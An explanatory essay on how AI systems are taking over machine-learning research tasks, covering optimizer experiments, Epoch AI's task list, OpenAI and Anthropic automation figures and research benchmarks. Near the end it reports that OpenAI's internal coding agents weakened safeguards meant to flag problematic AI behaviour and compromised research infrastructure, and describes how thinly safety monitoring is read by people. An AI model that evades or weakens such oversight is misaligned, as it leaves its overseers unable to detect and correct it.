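# Automating AI research: which machine-learning tasks AI takes over first, and what the economics implies

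## What work goes into building an AI model, and what does it mean to automate it?

Automated AI research is the use of AI systems to make AI systems better. The work ranges from science, such as devising a new way to train a model, to engineering, such as finding out why a training job crashed overnight. Many writers call all of it "AI R&D". OpenAI, Anthropic and other leading AI companies already use their own models for part of it, and people disagree about how much that matters. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held in July 2025 for researchers, forecasters and policy experts. According to the report, some observers see the start of a feedback loop in which AI improves AI at a growing pace, while others see a change about as dramatic as the move from paper to spreadsheets.

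### How an improvement gets into a model

A language model is a mathematical function that takes in text and predicts what comes next, using billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. In the first stage, pretraining, the model processes trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), and the training program adjusts the parameters after each batch to improve the predictions slightly. Post-training then teaches the model to follow instructions and solve problems. One method is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the program strengthens whatever led to high scores. Running a trained model, whether for a customer or for the lab itself, is called inference. The boundaries between training stages are loose. Hugging Face's *SmolLM3*, an account of a small open model, describes a further stage after the main pretraining, called "mid-training",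 which included 100 billion extra tokens to teach the model to handle longer texts.

All of this takes computing power, or compute. A lab has to split its compute between final training runs, inference for customers, and trying out ideas. The last share is called experiment compute.

Muon, an optimizer that many teams have adopted since 2024, is an example of how researchers try out a change. At each training step, the program computes a gradient, which gives the direction to move every parameter to reduce the model's error, or loss. The optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into changes to the parameters. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the default optimizer for nearly a decade was AdamW, which sizes the step for each parameter separately. Keller Jordan and colleagues then proposed Muon, which treats a whole matrix of parameters as one object. Muon keeps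 a running average of recent gradients in a matrix M. This matrix can be factored as M = UΣVᵀ, where U and V hold a set of directions and Σ holds the strength of each. Muon drops the strengths and moves the parameters by roughly UVᵀ, so that a few strong directions no longer dominate the update. The aim is to reach the same loss in about half the training steps.

An idea like that is of little use until someone has written code for it that runs fast on many chips. Someone also has to prepare the training data and the tests that will show whether the change helped. The next step is to run small experiments. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026) describes those behind Tucano 2, a family of open Portuguese language models. The team trained two models on about 25 billion tokens each, one with AdamW alone and one with Muon for part of the parameters. Both used the learning-rate schedule planned for the real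 run: 2,000 steps of warm-up, 9,000 at a steady rate and about 1,000 of cooldown. The size of the gradient varied less from one step to the next with Muon (0.077) than without it (0.191). Based on such results, the team adopted Muon for most of the network and kept AdamW for the remaining layers.

Experimental results can be hard to interpret. *Muon* (2025) reported that, across several model sizes, the optimizer it is named after reached any given loss with 48% to 52% of the computation that AdamW needed. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) compared the two optimizers from matched starting points on two language models and two image models. Muon had the lower loss in all 20 paired tests when both optimizers were given equal data. But AdamW was ahead on the language models when they were compared by training time, and the standard Muon code alone took up more than half of that time. So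 which optimizer is better depends on whether a lab is short of data or time.

A comparison can also be unfair if the existing method was tuned less carefully than the new one. *Tune the Baseline First* (2026) examined a refinement of Muon that changes its weight decay, which gently pulls the parameters towards zero. About 90% of the refinement's reported advantage at small scale disappeared once the ordinary version was tuned with equal care. The remaining advantage grew with model size. A researcher who looks only at a small trial could therefore adopt a change that does nothing or reject one that would have helped at larger scale.

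That is why scaling up is a task in itself. According to *MuonAll* (2025), Liu and colleagues got Muon to work on large models by adding weight decay and adjusting the size of the update for each group of parameters. With these changes they trained Moonlight, a model with 16 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active at a time, on 5.7 trillion tokens. Finally, somebody has to decide whether to include the change in the next main training run, where a mistake is expensive.

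The expense and untidiness of building a model are clearer from open projects than from company announcements. In Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), the team complained that published research shows only what worked and leaves out the late-night debugging and sudden jumps in the loss. According to the playbook, "every big model starts with a small ablation", a trial that changes one thing and holds the rest fixed. For SmolLM3, the team ran most ablations on a model with 1 billion parameters, trained on 45 billion tokens, according to the *Smol Training Playbook Reading Note* (2025). The final model had 3 billion parameters and was trained on 11 trillion tokens, more than 240 times as many. According to *What training a world-class LLM looks like*, a summary of the playbook, ablations and debugging still took over 160,000 hours of processor time, more than half as much as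 the final run, and the team had to restart that run after 1 trillion tokens.

OpenAI's September account of its own research, *Research acceleration* (2026), describes much the same sequence. Its researchers design improvements, write evaluations, build the infrastructure to test ideas at scale, catch bugs and unsafe behaviour during training, and merge the successful ideas into a core training run. The company noted that a failure at any of these steps can hold up the entire loop.

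### Epoch AI's list of tasks

To measure how much of this work AI does, we need to divide it into tasks. Toner and colleagues start with the two main jobs at AI companies. Research scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, interpret unexpected results and allocate compute. Research engineers write the code, watch the runs, fix bugs and assemble datasets. This division of labour is sensible, but it is too coarse for tracking automation, because AI can do much more of some tasks than others within the same job. For two kinds of engineering work, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) reports that agents at the company completed on their own 79% of tasks that involved watching a training run, but 25% of tasks that involved writing the software that serves a model to users.

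Economists who study automation usually use O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database that describes about 1,000 jobs and the tasks and skills they involve. The O\*NET Center's *AI Impact Review* found that much of the research on AI and work draws on it. Its closest match to a researcher at an AI company is "Computer and Information Research Scientists", which has 15 tasks. The first is "Analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software". That description is broad enough to cover every step in the story of Muon as well as repairing a hospital's booking system.

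In June 2026, Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* proposed a finer breakdown of this work. Epoch AI is a research group that studies trends in AI. Jean-Stanislas Denain, Joe Kwon and Anson Ho drew on earlier literature and their own brainstorming to list more than sixty tasks that people do at leading labs, then sorted them into six phases. The table shows these phases alongside the Muon example.

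| Phase | Work in this phase | In the case of Muon |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | What to work on, what to continue, where to put resources | Whether a new optimizer deserves any compute |
| Design | Research ideas and engineering plans | The new update rule, and the plan for a fair trial |
| Build | Code and datasets | A fast implementation, and the training text |
| Run | Training and evaluation runs, hardware, serving | The 25-billion-token pilot |
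| Analyse | Experiments, models, deployment, outside work | Whether the gain is real and will last at scale |
| Communicate | Findings, feedback, status, decisions | The write-up that persuades others to adopt it |

Each phase has subdivisions, which contain the tasks. Run, for example, is divided into monitoring runs, keeping large clusters of hardware healthy, and keeping the service to users stable. Monitoring means watching training and evaluation runs, catching problems as they emerge and getting the run back to a healthy state. When the three were unsure whether to split a task, they split it if AI would plausibly take over its parts at very different times. They divided tasks more finely where the work calls for research taste, the skill of choosing which problems, ideas and experiments are worth pursuing, because people disagree most about that. They also considered sorting the tasks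 by pretraining, post-training and inference, but dropped the idea because tasks like writing experiment code would have appeared under every heading.

Denain, Kwon and Ho gave every task a rating for how far current AI automates it:

| Automation level | What AI does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing of use |
| 1 | Marginal help: now and then convenient for looking something up, brainstorming or polishing text, with no change in how the work gets done or by whom |
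| 2 | Assists: parts of the task go noticeably faster or better, while a person does most of the steering and reviews everything |
| 3 | Collaborates: AI does large chunks under close direction, and a person makes the decisions and joins the pieces together |
| 4 | Leads: AI completes most of the task from a general request, and a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the result |
| 5 | Autonomous: AI does the task from start to finish with little or no human involvement |

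A researcher who asks a chatbot for a few lines of code, pastes them into an editor and checks them is at about level 2. If the same researcher can write "test Muon against AdamW on our small model" and come back to a finished comparison that needs only approval, they are at level 4.

The three describe the ratings as quite subjective and suggest that labs could do better with internal benchmarks. A note on the newsletter version says the views are theirs and not necessarily Epoch AI's. They also point out that the list follows the way people work today. Human researchers write memos of key findings, for example, but AI systems may never need to if they have other ways of passing on results. If AI came to make progress by routes that look nothing like human research, the list would miss it. The number of tasks at level 5 also doesn't show what share of research AI has automated, because the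 tasks differ in how much time they take and how much depends on them. Nobody yet knows which tasks AI would have to master before progress sped up sharply. Still, the list is already useful as a common vocabulary. OpenAI used it in September 2026 to classify what its researchers ask AI to do.

### A task, a job and the whole loop

AI now does most of its research work as an agent, which is a language model that runs in a loop with tools. The model writes a command, a program executes it and returns the output, and the model chooses the next command. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company came to use agents. Staff first copied short snippets of code from chatbots. In 2025 agents began editing whole files, and by 2026 they were running code and handing hours of work to other agents.

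A job is a bundle of tasks, so an agent can take over some of them without replacing the person doing the job. That person has to stay as long as one essential task needs them, though they will spend their day differently. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* tests a job task by task, trying the best available agents on real tasks from the writer's own work. Some tasks are harder than others. Anthropic describes how its employees advance from tasks that someone else has specified ("The export button isn't working, please fix it") to goals for which they find the method themselves, such as working out why a network slows down under load. The most senior people decide which problems to work on. Anthropic says its models now handle much of the first two kinds of work but remain well behind people in choosing goals.

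While a person stays in the job, the usual measure of AI's effect is uplift, the ratio of what a researcher produces with AI to what the same researcher would produce without it. Someone who completes three experiments in the time that one used to take has an uplift of 3 on that work. Survey estimates of uplift depend heavily on how the question is worded. In March 2026, Anthropic asked its research staff to compare their output using its best model with their output using no AI, counting only the kinds of projects they would have taken on anyway. Without that last condition, the answers would also have included work that nobody would have thought worth doing by hand.

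Automating the whole loop is much harder. AI systems would have to carry out every necessary part of the cycle, including the decisions, and the resulting model would then start building the next one. Anthropic uses "recursive self-improvement" to mean an AI system designing and developing its own successor fully autonomously, and says it has not reached this point. OpenAI's November report uses the same term for any process by which AI accelerates the development of future AI. Recursive self-improvement is already under way by OpenAI's definition but not by Anthropic's, so a headline about a lab's "progress towards recursive self-improvement" could mean either. The stricter definition is more useful if it also requires each successor to be better than the last at building the next. Without that requirement, it would cover a fully automated lab that might only produce new models at a steady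 pace. Whether the pace would rise depends on how quickly further improvements become harder to find. In OpenAI's September account, people still set the research priorities, judged which ideas and results to pursue, and decided whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

I. J. Good, an early computer scientist, described the idea of AI designing better AI in the mid-1960s. He imagined a machine that surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. He wrote that the result would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. His argument gives no rate for the explosion, and it leaves out whatever the machine would need besides intelligence, such as computers for testing its designs.

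In the decades that followed, researchers automated far more modest tasks. Before training starts, someone has to choose settings called hyperparameters, such as the size of each step. By the early 2010s, programs could search for good values by trying some, recording the results and picking the next ones to try. In 2016 Barret Zoph and Quoc Le at Google extended the approach to the layout of the network. One neural network proposed designs for another and received the accuracy of each trained design as its reward. In both kinds of search, a person still chose the problem, fixed the range of options and decided how to score them. Such a program could have made the comparison between AdamW and Muon fairer by finding the best weight decay for each, but it could not have come up with Muon unless someone had already included that rule in the range of its search.

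## Which tasks do AI systems already do inside AI labs?

In the 2010s, search programs tuned settings within limits that a person had fixed. Agents at AI companies now watch training runs, answer technical questions, write most of the code and help interpret results, though they do some of these tasks much better than others. The most detailed evidence is OpenAI's report of November 2026, which gives success rates for particular kinds of work. As with most of the evidence on this question, the company is reporting on itself.

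### Success rates at OpenAI

The table ranks tasks by how often OpenAI's agents completed them without human help. The rates for monitoring, launching and serving code come from the summary of OpenAI's report. The rates for technical help and environments come from a Russian news article, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The rates for communication, analysis and research infrastructure come from TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

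| Task | What it involves | Completed without human help |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | Watching for crashes and other problems while a model trains | 79% |
| Technical help | Answering researchers' technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | Writing up findings, feedback and status reports | 69% |
| Analysis | Making sense of experiments and of how models behave | 58% |
| Research infrastructure | Writing the software that experiments run on | 43% |
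| Launching training runs | Setting up a run and starting it | 35% |
| Training and evaluation environments | Building the settings in which a model practises or takes a test | 29% |
| Inference and serving code | Writing the software that runs a finished model for users | 25% |
| Priorities, approval of large runs, release | Deciding what to work on, what to scale up and what to put into use | No rate: people decide |

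EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports measurements from August 1 to October 18. The estimated success rates for communication and analysis each average over many different tasks, because these categories match whole phases of Epoch AI's list.

Agents succeeded more than twice as often at monitoring runs as at launching them, though both tasks belong to the "Run" phase of that list. A monitoring agent has fairly clear signals to go on, such as a crash or a jump in the loss. Whoever launches a run has to combine the right code, data, settings and machines, and may find out hours later that one of them was wrong. The claim that "AI can do the coding" is also too broad to be of much use, because agents did noticeably better at code for the company's own experiments than at code for serving models to users.

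Agents succeeded less often on longer tasks. In October, they finished 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours, up from 23% and 13% in March.

The success rate drops less from shorter to longer tasks than it would if agents ran the same risk of failure in every hour of work. At a constant risk, an agent that completed 46% of three-hour tasks would complete only 0.46 × 0.46, or about 21%, of six-hour tasks. The actual rate for the longer group was 35%, so length isn't the only thing that makes a task hard. Agents probably handle some kinds of work well at either length and fail early at other kinds, which would fit the wide spread in the table. Researchers may also be choosier about which long tasks they hand over.

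### How OpenAI judged success

For its September report, OpenAI had an AI agent classify the outcome of each task and estimated how long a person would have needed for it. The company left out tasks with an uncertain outcome and data points based on fewer than 50 sessions or fewer than 50 users. Leaving out the uncertain tasks could change the success rate quite a lot. If 40 tasks out of 100 clearly succeed, 40 clearly fail and 20 are unclear, the published rate is 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 60%.

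TechRadar notes that assignments that look complete can contain mistakes that take a person substantial work to correct. An automatic judge might miss some of these mistakes, which would inflate success rates most for work whose quality takes time to show, such as analyzing an experiment, and least for work that visibly runs or crashes.

A bigger problem is that the rates cover only the tasks that researchers chose to delegate. Suppose a lab's researchers delegate 50 easy tasks and 50 hard ones, and agents complete 80% of the easy tasks and 20% of the hard ones. The overall rate is 50%. If the researchers learn to keep half of the hard tasks for themselves, the rate rises to 60% with the same model. If they grow bolder and delegate 150 hard tasks, the rate falls to 35%. Even a better model that completed 30% of the hard tasks would then score only about 43%, which would look like a decline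 from the original 50%.

OpenAI itself warned that stronger models and better choices about what to delegate could both have contributed to the rise since March, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Grouping tasks by length only partly separates the two effects, because two three-hour tasks can differ greatly in difficulty. In September, the company's impression was that researchers were delegating longer and higher-level work than before, which would have lowered the rates. The doubling is good evidence that agents now finish more of the work delegated to them, but weaker evidence of how much the models themselves improved.

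The September and November figures also aren't directly comparable, because OpenAI changed its method between the two reports, according to EconoTimes. In September, a task could count as a success even if a person had stepped in. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. The November rates count only tasks that agents finished without intervention, so a single short correction removes a task from that count even if the agent did nearly all of the work.

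### What researchers hand over

OpenAI first used agents in its research mainly to write code. For the September report, the company sorted its agents' text and code into the phases on Epoch AI's list and counted the tokens in each. In January, code for research and infrastructure was the largest category. By August, every category had grown, with notable growth in technical help and in the monitoring of runs. High-level planning was still a minimal fraction of the total.

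Researchers took up agents in a different order from the one in the table. They used agents for code first, but by autumn the agents needed less help with monitoring than with code. Token counts are a rough measure of how much agents do. A large program takes many thousands of tokens, while a planning decision such as "stop this project" takes three or four, so planning would look small even if agents did a good deal of it.

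OpenAI also has evidence that doesn't depend on an AI judge. Several of its teams held office hours where researchers could bring experiments that weren't working. OpenAI reports that attendance declined in 2026 and that one team stopped holding the sessions. Posts also fell in one of the main internal channels where researchers ask other teams for technical support, and the company knows of no other human-run channel that took up the questions. Researchers have a strong interest in getting correct answers, so the drop in questions to colleagues is some evidence that AI gives them useful technical help, consistent with the 72% success rate for such help.

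Agent activity also grew quickly. Before June 2026, agents at OpenAI's research organisation ran for less time in total than people worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 agent-workdays per workday of human labour. The Rundown AI gives a later figure of 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per day, and adds that running time is a poor measure of output quality. An agent that runs all night without making progress still adds to the total. OpenAI counts everyone in its research organisation as a "researcher", including people who build infrastructure or manage projects, so these figures don't describe scientists alone.

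OpenAI announced in the September report that it had met its goal, set the previous autumn, of building an "automated research intern" by September 2026. The company uses this term for a system that does clearly specified research work under human direction, including some work that would take a skilled researcher several days. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

The milestone is less impressive than it can sound. In October, OpenAI's agents failed to complete about two thirds of four-to-eight-hour tasks on their own, and a task of a few days is several times as long. That result is compatible with the milestone because the definition of the intern allows for human direction. The definition also covers only well-defined tasks, so someone else has to define them. The September report gives no pass mark, such as a required completion rate on multi-day tasks, so outsiders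 can't check whether OpenAI met its goal.

### How much of the work Claude does at Anthropic

Anthropic uses an index to estimate how much of its research and development work its model Claude does, rather than how often agents succeed. The company described the index in September 2026 in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The index uses the same six automation levels as Epoch AI's list and, according to The Rundown AI, weights each task by human working time.

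By this measure, the share of work that Claude "led" (level 4, where a person mainly supervises) rose from less than 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude diagnoses a broken data-processing pipeline, repairs it and tests the repair, then asks an engineer whether to deploy it.

Level 3, "AI collaborates", is much more common. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), from the AI-risk research organisation Apollo Research, quotes Anthropic's estimate that more than 90% of its work is at level 3 or above. Claude leads 26% of the work, so at least 64% is at level 3, where a person still makes the decisions. None of the tasks Anthropic measured was at level 5, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026).

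News coverage has reported the 90% figure imprecisely. Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) describes it as the share of tasks in which Claude takes part in some way. That would include asking Claude to polish a researcher's paragraph, which is level 1. Pistillo and colleagues quote wording that makes a much stronger claim.

The index has weaknesses. Claude provides some of the ratings, so it is judging its own contribution. The weighting could also mislead. If the weights follow the hours people spend on each task today, a task loses weight as Claude takes it over, and the index would understate automation. If the weights come from an earlier period, they may miss work that exists only because of AI, such as supervising dozens of agents.

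Much of the gap between Anthropic's 90% and OpenAI's success rates of 25% to 79% comes from what each company counts. Suppose an agent writes a component of a serving system, an engineer corrects its approach once, and the agent then finishes the job. Under OpenAI's November measure, the task would count as a failure because the agent didn't complete it on its own. On Anthropic's scale, the same task could be at level 3 or even level 4. The companies' agents may also differ in ability, but these figures can't show by how much.

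Anthropic reported that Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code merged into the company's shared codebase before February 2025, when the company released its coding agent, Claude Code, as a research preview. Anthropic also reported that the share had passed 80% by May 2026. By November it was above 90%, according to a statement that Pistillo and colleagues quote.

The share of merged code that Claude writes is a poor measure of how much direction Claude needed. If an engineer planned a change in detail, rejected Claude's first two attempts and merged the third, Claude would still count as the author, and the rejected attempts would not be counted. Claude can therefore write nine tenths of the merged code while leading only about a quarter of the work.

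Anthropic counts a Claude Code session as successful if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing corrections, as judged by another copy of Claude. On the most open-ended problems, where even the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like, the success rate rose from about 26% to 76% in the six months to May 2026.

In one case, a routine upgrade started crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the cluster and a little text about the problem. Claude tested one setting at a time until it found the debugging option that caused the crashes, then reproduced the fault and confirmed a fix. The work took about two hours, and Anthropic estimates that a person would have needed two to three days.

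That result can't be compared with OpenAI's much lower 35% on tasks of four to eight hours, because Anthropic sorts its sessions by how open-ended the problem is, while OpenAI sorts tasks by how long a person would need. An open-ended problem may be short. Each company also uses its own AI judge, and neither judge has graded the other company's tasks. The crash was unusually well suited to an agent, since a job either crashes or doesn't, and Claude could keep running tests until it found the cause.

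### Evidence from other developers

A small Chinese project also used AI agents. *ZGCM-1* (2026) describes an open language model with about 7 billion parameters, which a team at the Zhongguancun Academy and the Zhongguancun Institute of Artificial Intelligence trained from scratch. Each researcher directed groups of agents that managed the computer cluster, prepared data and ran quick diagnostic tests. The agents shared background notes from the researchers, scripts the team had already validated, and lessons from earlier debugging.

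Nine core contributors to the project then rated how independently the agents had worked on different kinds of task. They gave higher ratings to experimentation, monitoring and deployment than to the design of the architecture and the learning algorithm, where the agents depended more on human judgment and direction. These ratings are closer to informed opinion than measurement, because there were only nine raters and all of them had worked on the project. The result for monitoring has some support from another team, with a far smaller model and different working habits, that also put monitoring near the top.

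One of the team's experiments shows why architecture is harder to delegate. In a standard language model, every layer can use all of the earlier text, which is slow when the text is long. The team tried designs in which most layers use only a short window of text, and trained each version on 10 billion tokens. With five windowed layers for every full one, the model had a loss of 1.93, the same as the standard design, and was the fastest version. With three windowed layers per full one, the loss was 1.92, but the model was a little slower. The team chose the faster version. An agent can run this comparison and report the numbers, but deciding whether 0.01 of loss is worth the extra time requires knowing what the model is for.

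The ZGCM-1 contributors rated deployment among the more autonomous kinds of work, while code for inference and serving has the lowest success rate in OpenAI's table. The two seem to disagree, probably because they define deployment differently.

For a small open model, deployment can mean getting the finished model to run, and the agents could draw on validated scripts and workflows. OpenAI's category covers writing the software that serves its models to users, where a mistake can slow down or break the service. The two teams also measured independence differently. The Chinese contributors gave a general impression, while OpenAI counted tasks that needed no intervention. Settling the matter would require measuring both kinds of work in the same way.

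Google has also released data on how its staff use AI, according to Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Naam argues that the records from Google and OpenAI show agents handling much shorter tasks in real work than on benchmarks, because real work is messier. Naam also finds that the length of task OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time grew more slowly from June to October than prominent forecasts implied. Naam's point about the gap between benchmarks and real work is fair. The slow growth is less certain, because the same pattern would appear if researchers gave agents harder tasks as the agents improved.

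Companies will remain hard to compare while each one picks its own measures. Pistillo and colleagues complain that companies disclose this information voluntarily and sporadically, and propose a minimum standard for reporting it to the US government.

### What people still check and decide

Pistillo and colleagues divide AI research into execution, review and decision-making, and argue that companies are close to handing execution over to AI entirely. OpenAI's figures don't support that for every task, since its agents still failed or needed help on about two thirds of training launches and three quarters of the serving code.

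Code review is moving to AI too. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer reads proposed code changes before anyone can merge them. Anthropic checked this tool against past failures of its claude.ai service and found that it would have caught roughly a third of the bugs responsible, which the company's engineers had missed.

AI also does most of the monitoring for harmful behaviour by agents. According to Pistillo and colleagues, Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 session records a week, and people read about 50 of them. The monitors flag one or two records in every thousand, so people read at most about one in a million of all records. This figure covers only safety monitoring; the engineer who requested the work may well check it, and at level 4 a person still approves the result. But the monitoring matters because agents can interfere with it. EconoTimes reports that, according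 to OpenAI, two of the company's internal coding agents weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour.

People still make most decisions, from OpenAI's research priorities to the approval of large runs. Pistillo and colleagues find that senior staff and safety committees at AI companies still make the consequential ones, such as whether to release a model. Elsewhere they take the 26% of work that Claude leads as a sign that companies are increasingly handing such decisions to AI. The figure doesn't show this, because "leads" describes who carries out a task under supervision. Claude could lead a lot of debugging without approving any releases.

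METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff in autumn 2026. It concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, according to a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

OpenAI twice paused or restricted work on its models in the summer of 2026. On July 20, it temporarily shut down a service it used for training after finding that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. For two weeks, it paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment. On August 7, it restricted work on its Astra model to more secure environments because of early evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities. In the following week, the computing power allocated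 to Astra-class models in the reinforcement-learning work that OpenAI analysed fell by a further 59%. Increased use by other models offset about 85% of that drop.

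## How good are AI agents at research tasks with a measurable score?

The success rates that AI companies publish depend on which tasks their researchers choose to delegate. Fixed tests avoid this problem because every agent gets the same task and the same program grades every result. They suit work with a clear numerical goal, such as making training code run faster. Agents have improved very quickly at this kind of work, and on some tests they beat skilled people. They do less well when they start from code that people have already spent a long time improving.

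### The basic loop

In March 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released autoresearch, a project in which a coding agent tries to improve the training of a small language model. The agent may edit only one file, the training code, which contains the network's design, the optimizer and the settings. According to the blog techntrek (2026), it may not change the data preparation or the scoring program, or install new software. A person writes the agent's instructions in plain English in a separate file.

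Data Science Dojo describes the loop roughly as follows:

1. The agent reads the instructions and all 630 lines of the training code.
2. It decides on a change, such as a different batch size, and edits the code.
3. It trains the model for five minutes on a single chip.
4. It reads the score and the amount of memory used.
5. If the score improved, it saves the change and builds on it. Otherwise it restores the old code and tries something else.

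The score is the average number of bits the model would need to encode each byte of text it hasn't seen in training. A model that predicts the text better needs fewer bits, so lower is better. Giving every run the same five minutes makes very different changes comparable. For example, a larger network may learn more from each token, but it processes fewer tokens in that time. This trade-off could differ on another chip, so the best design on one machine may not be the best on another.

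The loop runs about 12 experiments an hour. Karpathy let an agent work for two days, and it ran 700 experiments and found 20 improvements, according to Fortune (2026). When he applied all 20 to a larger model, its training time fell 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80, according to The Bitcoin Street Journal's *Karpathy reports 11% improvement in nanochat's leaderboard time via autoresearch* (2026). Some of the improvements fixed mistakes. For instance, the agent noticed that a scaling factor was missing from the attention mechanism, the part of the network that relates each token to earlier ones. Further changes from autoresearch cut the time to 1.65 hours, according to Apidog.

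The rule "keep whatever improves the score" can let in useless changes because the score is noisy. Two training runs of the same model with different random starting values end up with slightly different scores. If none of the 700 changes had any real effect, the agent would still beat its previous best by luck about six times on average. Some of the 20 improvements may therefore have been worthless, so Karpathy's test on the larger model was a useful check on the whole set.

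### Making code run faster

Anthropic has run a similar test on each of its models since May 2025. Claude gets code that trains a small language model on ordinary processors and has to make it run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. Clark's *Automating AI Research* reports that Claude Opus 4 reached an average of 2.9 times the original speed in May 2025, Opus 4.5 reached 16.5 times in November, Opus 4.6 reached 30 times in February 2026, and Claude Mythos Preview reached 52 times in April. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make the code four times as fast.

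Anthropic says Claude has become "superhuman" at this part of research. The gap between Claude's 52-fold speed-up and a person's fourfold one is smaller than it looks, because speed-ups multiply. Three fourfold speed-ups in a row would make the code 64 times as fast, so a person who took four to eight hours for each would reach 52 times after roughly 11 to 23 hours. It would probably take longer, since later speed-ups are usually harder to find, but Anthropic doesn't report how long people take to get past the first fourfold gain.

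Anthropic also warns that the result depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and cautions against reading it as a real-world training speed-up. Many engineers have already worked on a lab's main training code. The test is better evidence of how fast the models improved, since they all started from the same code.

Much of the speed of AI hardware comes from kernels, the small programs that carry out operations such as matrix multiplication on a chip. Writing kernels suits agents because a program can check whether a kernel gives the right answer and how long it takes. Clark notes that Meta already uses language models to generate kernels for its own systems, but that no kernel benchmark has become popular enough to show progress over time.

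*Coding Agents Won a GPU Contest* (High Learning Rate, August 2026) describes an entry by Ravi Theja, whose coding agents made more than 500 submissions. They sped up the Cholesky factorization, a standard matrix calculation, by a factor of 9.55 on Nvidia's B200 chip. Despite the title, the entry finished fifth. It is also hard to tell from the ranking how agents compare with people, since other entrants may have used agents too.

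An agent that keeps only its best version so far can get stuck, because some good designs can be reached only through worse ones. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, deals with this by keeping a collection of programs. It picks some of the better ones, uses a language model to propose changes, runs and scores the new versions, and adds the promising ones to the collection. Researchers call this evolutionary search, by analogy with mutation and selection.

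AlphaEvolve's savings are unusual because they come from systems Google actually uses. DeepMind reported that a scheduling rule AlphaEvolve found recovers on average 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing capacity. AlphaEvolve also found a 23% speedup for a kernel used to train Gemini models, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. The reduction in training time was much smaller than the kernel speedup because the kernel does only a small part of the work in training.

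Another 2025 project, ASI-ARCH, used a similar search to look for new network designs. Its agents proposed a design, wrote the code, trained a small model and analysed the result before proposing the next one. They ran 1,773 experiments and found more than 100 designs that the team considered better than existing ones. All of these use linear attention, a family of methods whose computation grows only in proportion to the length of the text. Because the models were small, the results don't show whether any of the designs would help a leading lab.

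### Racing against people

The NanoGPT speedrun is a harder test, because people have competed in it since May 2024. Contestants train a language model with 124 million parameters to a fixed loss on eight Nvidia H100 chips as quickly as possible. The Muon optimizer came out of this contest. In an April analysis, METR (2026) counted 77 records by 36 contributors, who together cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes.

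Four of those records credit an AI agent alongside a person. METR rated the agents' ideas as shallow to moderate, but found that recent human records didn't look very different. One agent found that the compiled code had been silently ignoring a setting, a bug people had missed for months. The records include only attempts that worked, so METR couldn't tell how many had failed or how much a person had guided the agents.

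In July, METR (2026) compared the cost of progress by agents and by people. It estimated that a 1% speed-up takes people about 16 hours of work, or $2,500, based on interviews with two experienced contestants and an AI model's estimates. It then gave six AI models about $10,000 each for computing and running costs and had them start from the March 2026 record.

Most of the apparent progress was noise. When METR re-tested the final code from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, it found no improvement. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 achieved real gains of about 1% and 1.5%, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. METR summarizes such results as an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an agent and a person achieve the same improvement. The agent does better on smaller budgets and the person on larger ones. For the six models, the horizon was between zero and about $3,000. The cost of the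 human work is very uncertain, but even a large error in it wouldn't make a 1.5% gain large.

Newer models have done much better on another version of the speedrun, which counts training steps instead of minutes. In August, Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* reported on 153 runs with 18 models, each run using eight Nvidia H200 chips. The longest lasted more than eight days. The agents knew that a better method existed but couldn't look it up because they had no internet access. The table shows some of their best results.

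| | Fewest training steps | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Starting code | 3,290 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 3,234 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 3,042 | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 3,018 | 39% |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | 2,930 | 52% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 2,920 | 54% |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 2,726 | 82% |
| Best human result claimed | 2,600 | 100% |

Fable 5's best run also lasted longest, but Prime Intellect found that Fable 5 and Opus 5 still led when every model had the same budget. The smaller differences between models mean little, because two runs of the same model were typically about 54 steps apart after 24 hours, and Prime Intellect reported only each model's best run.

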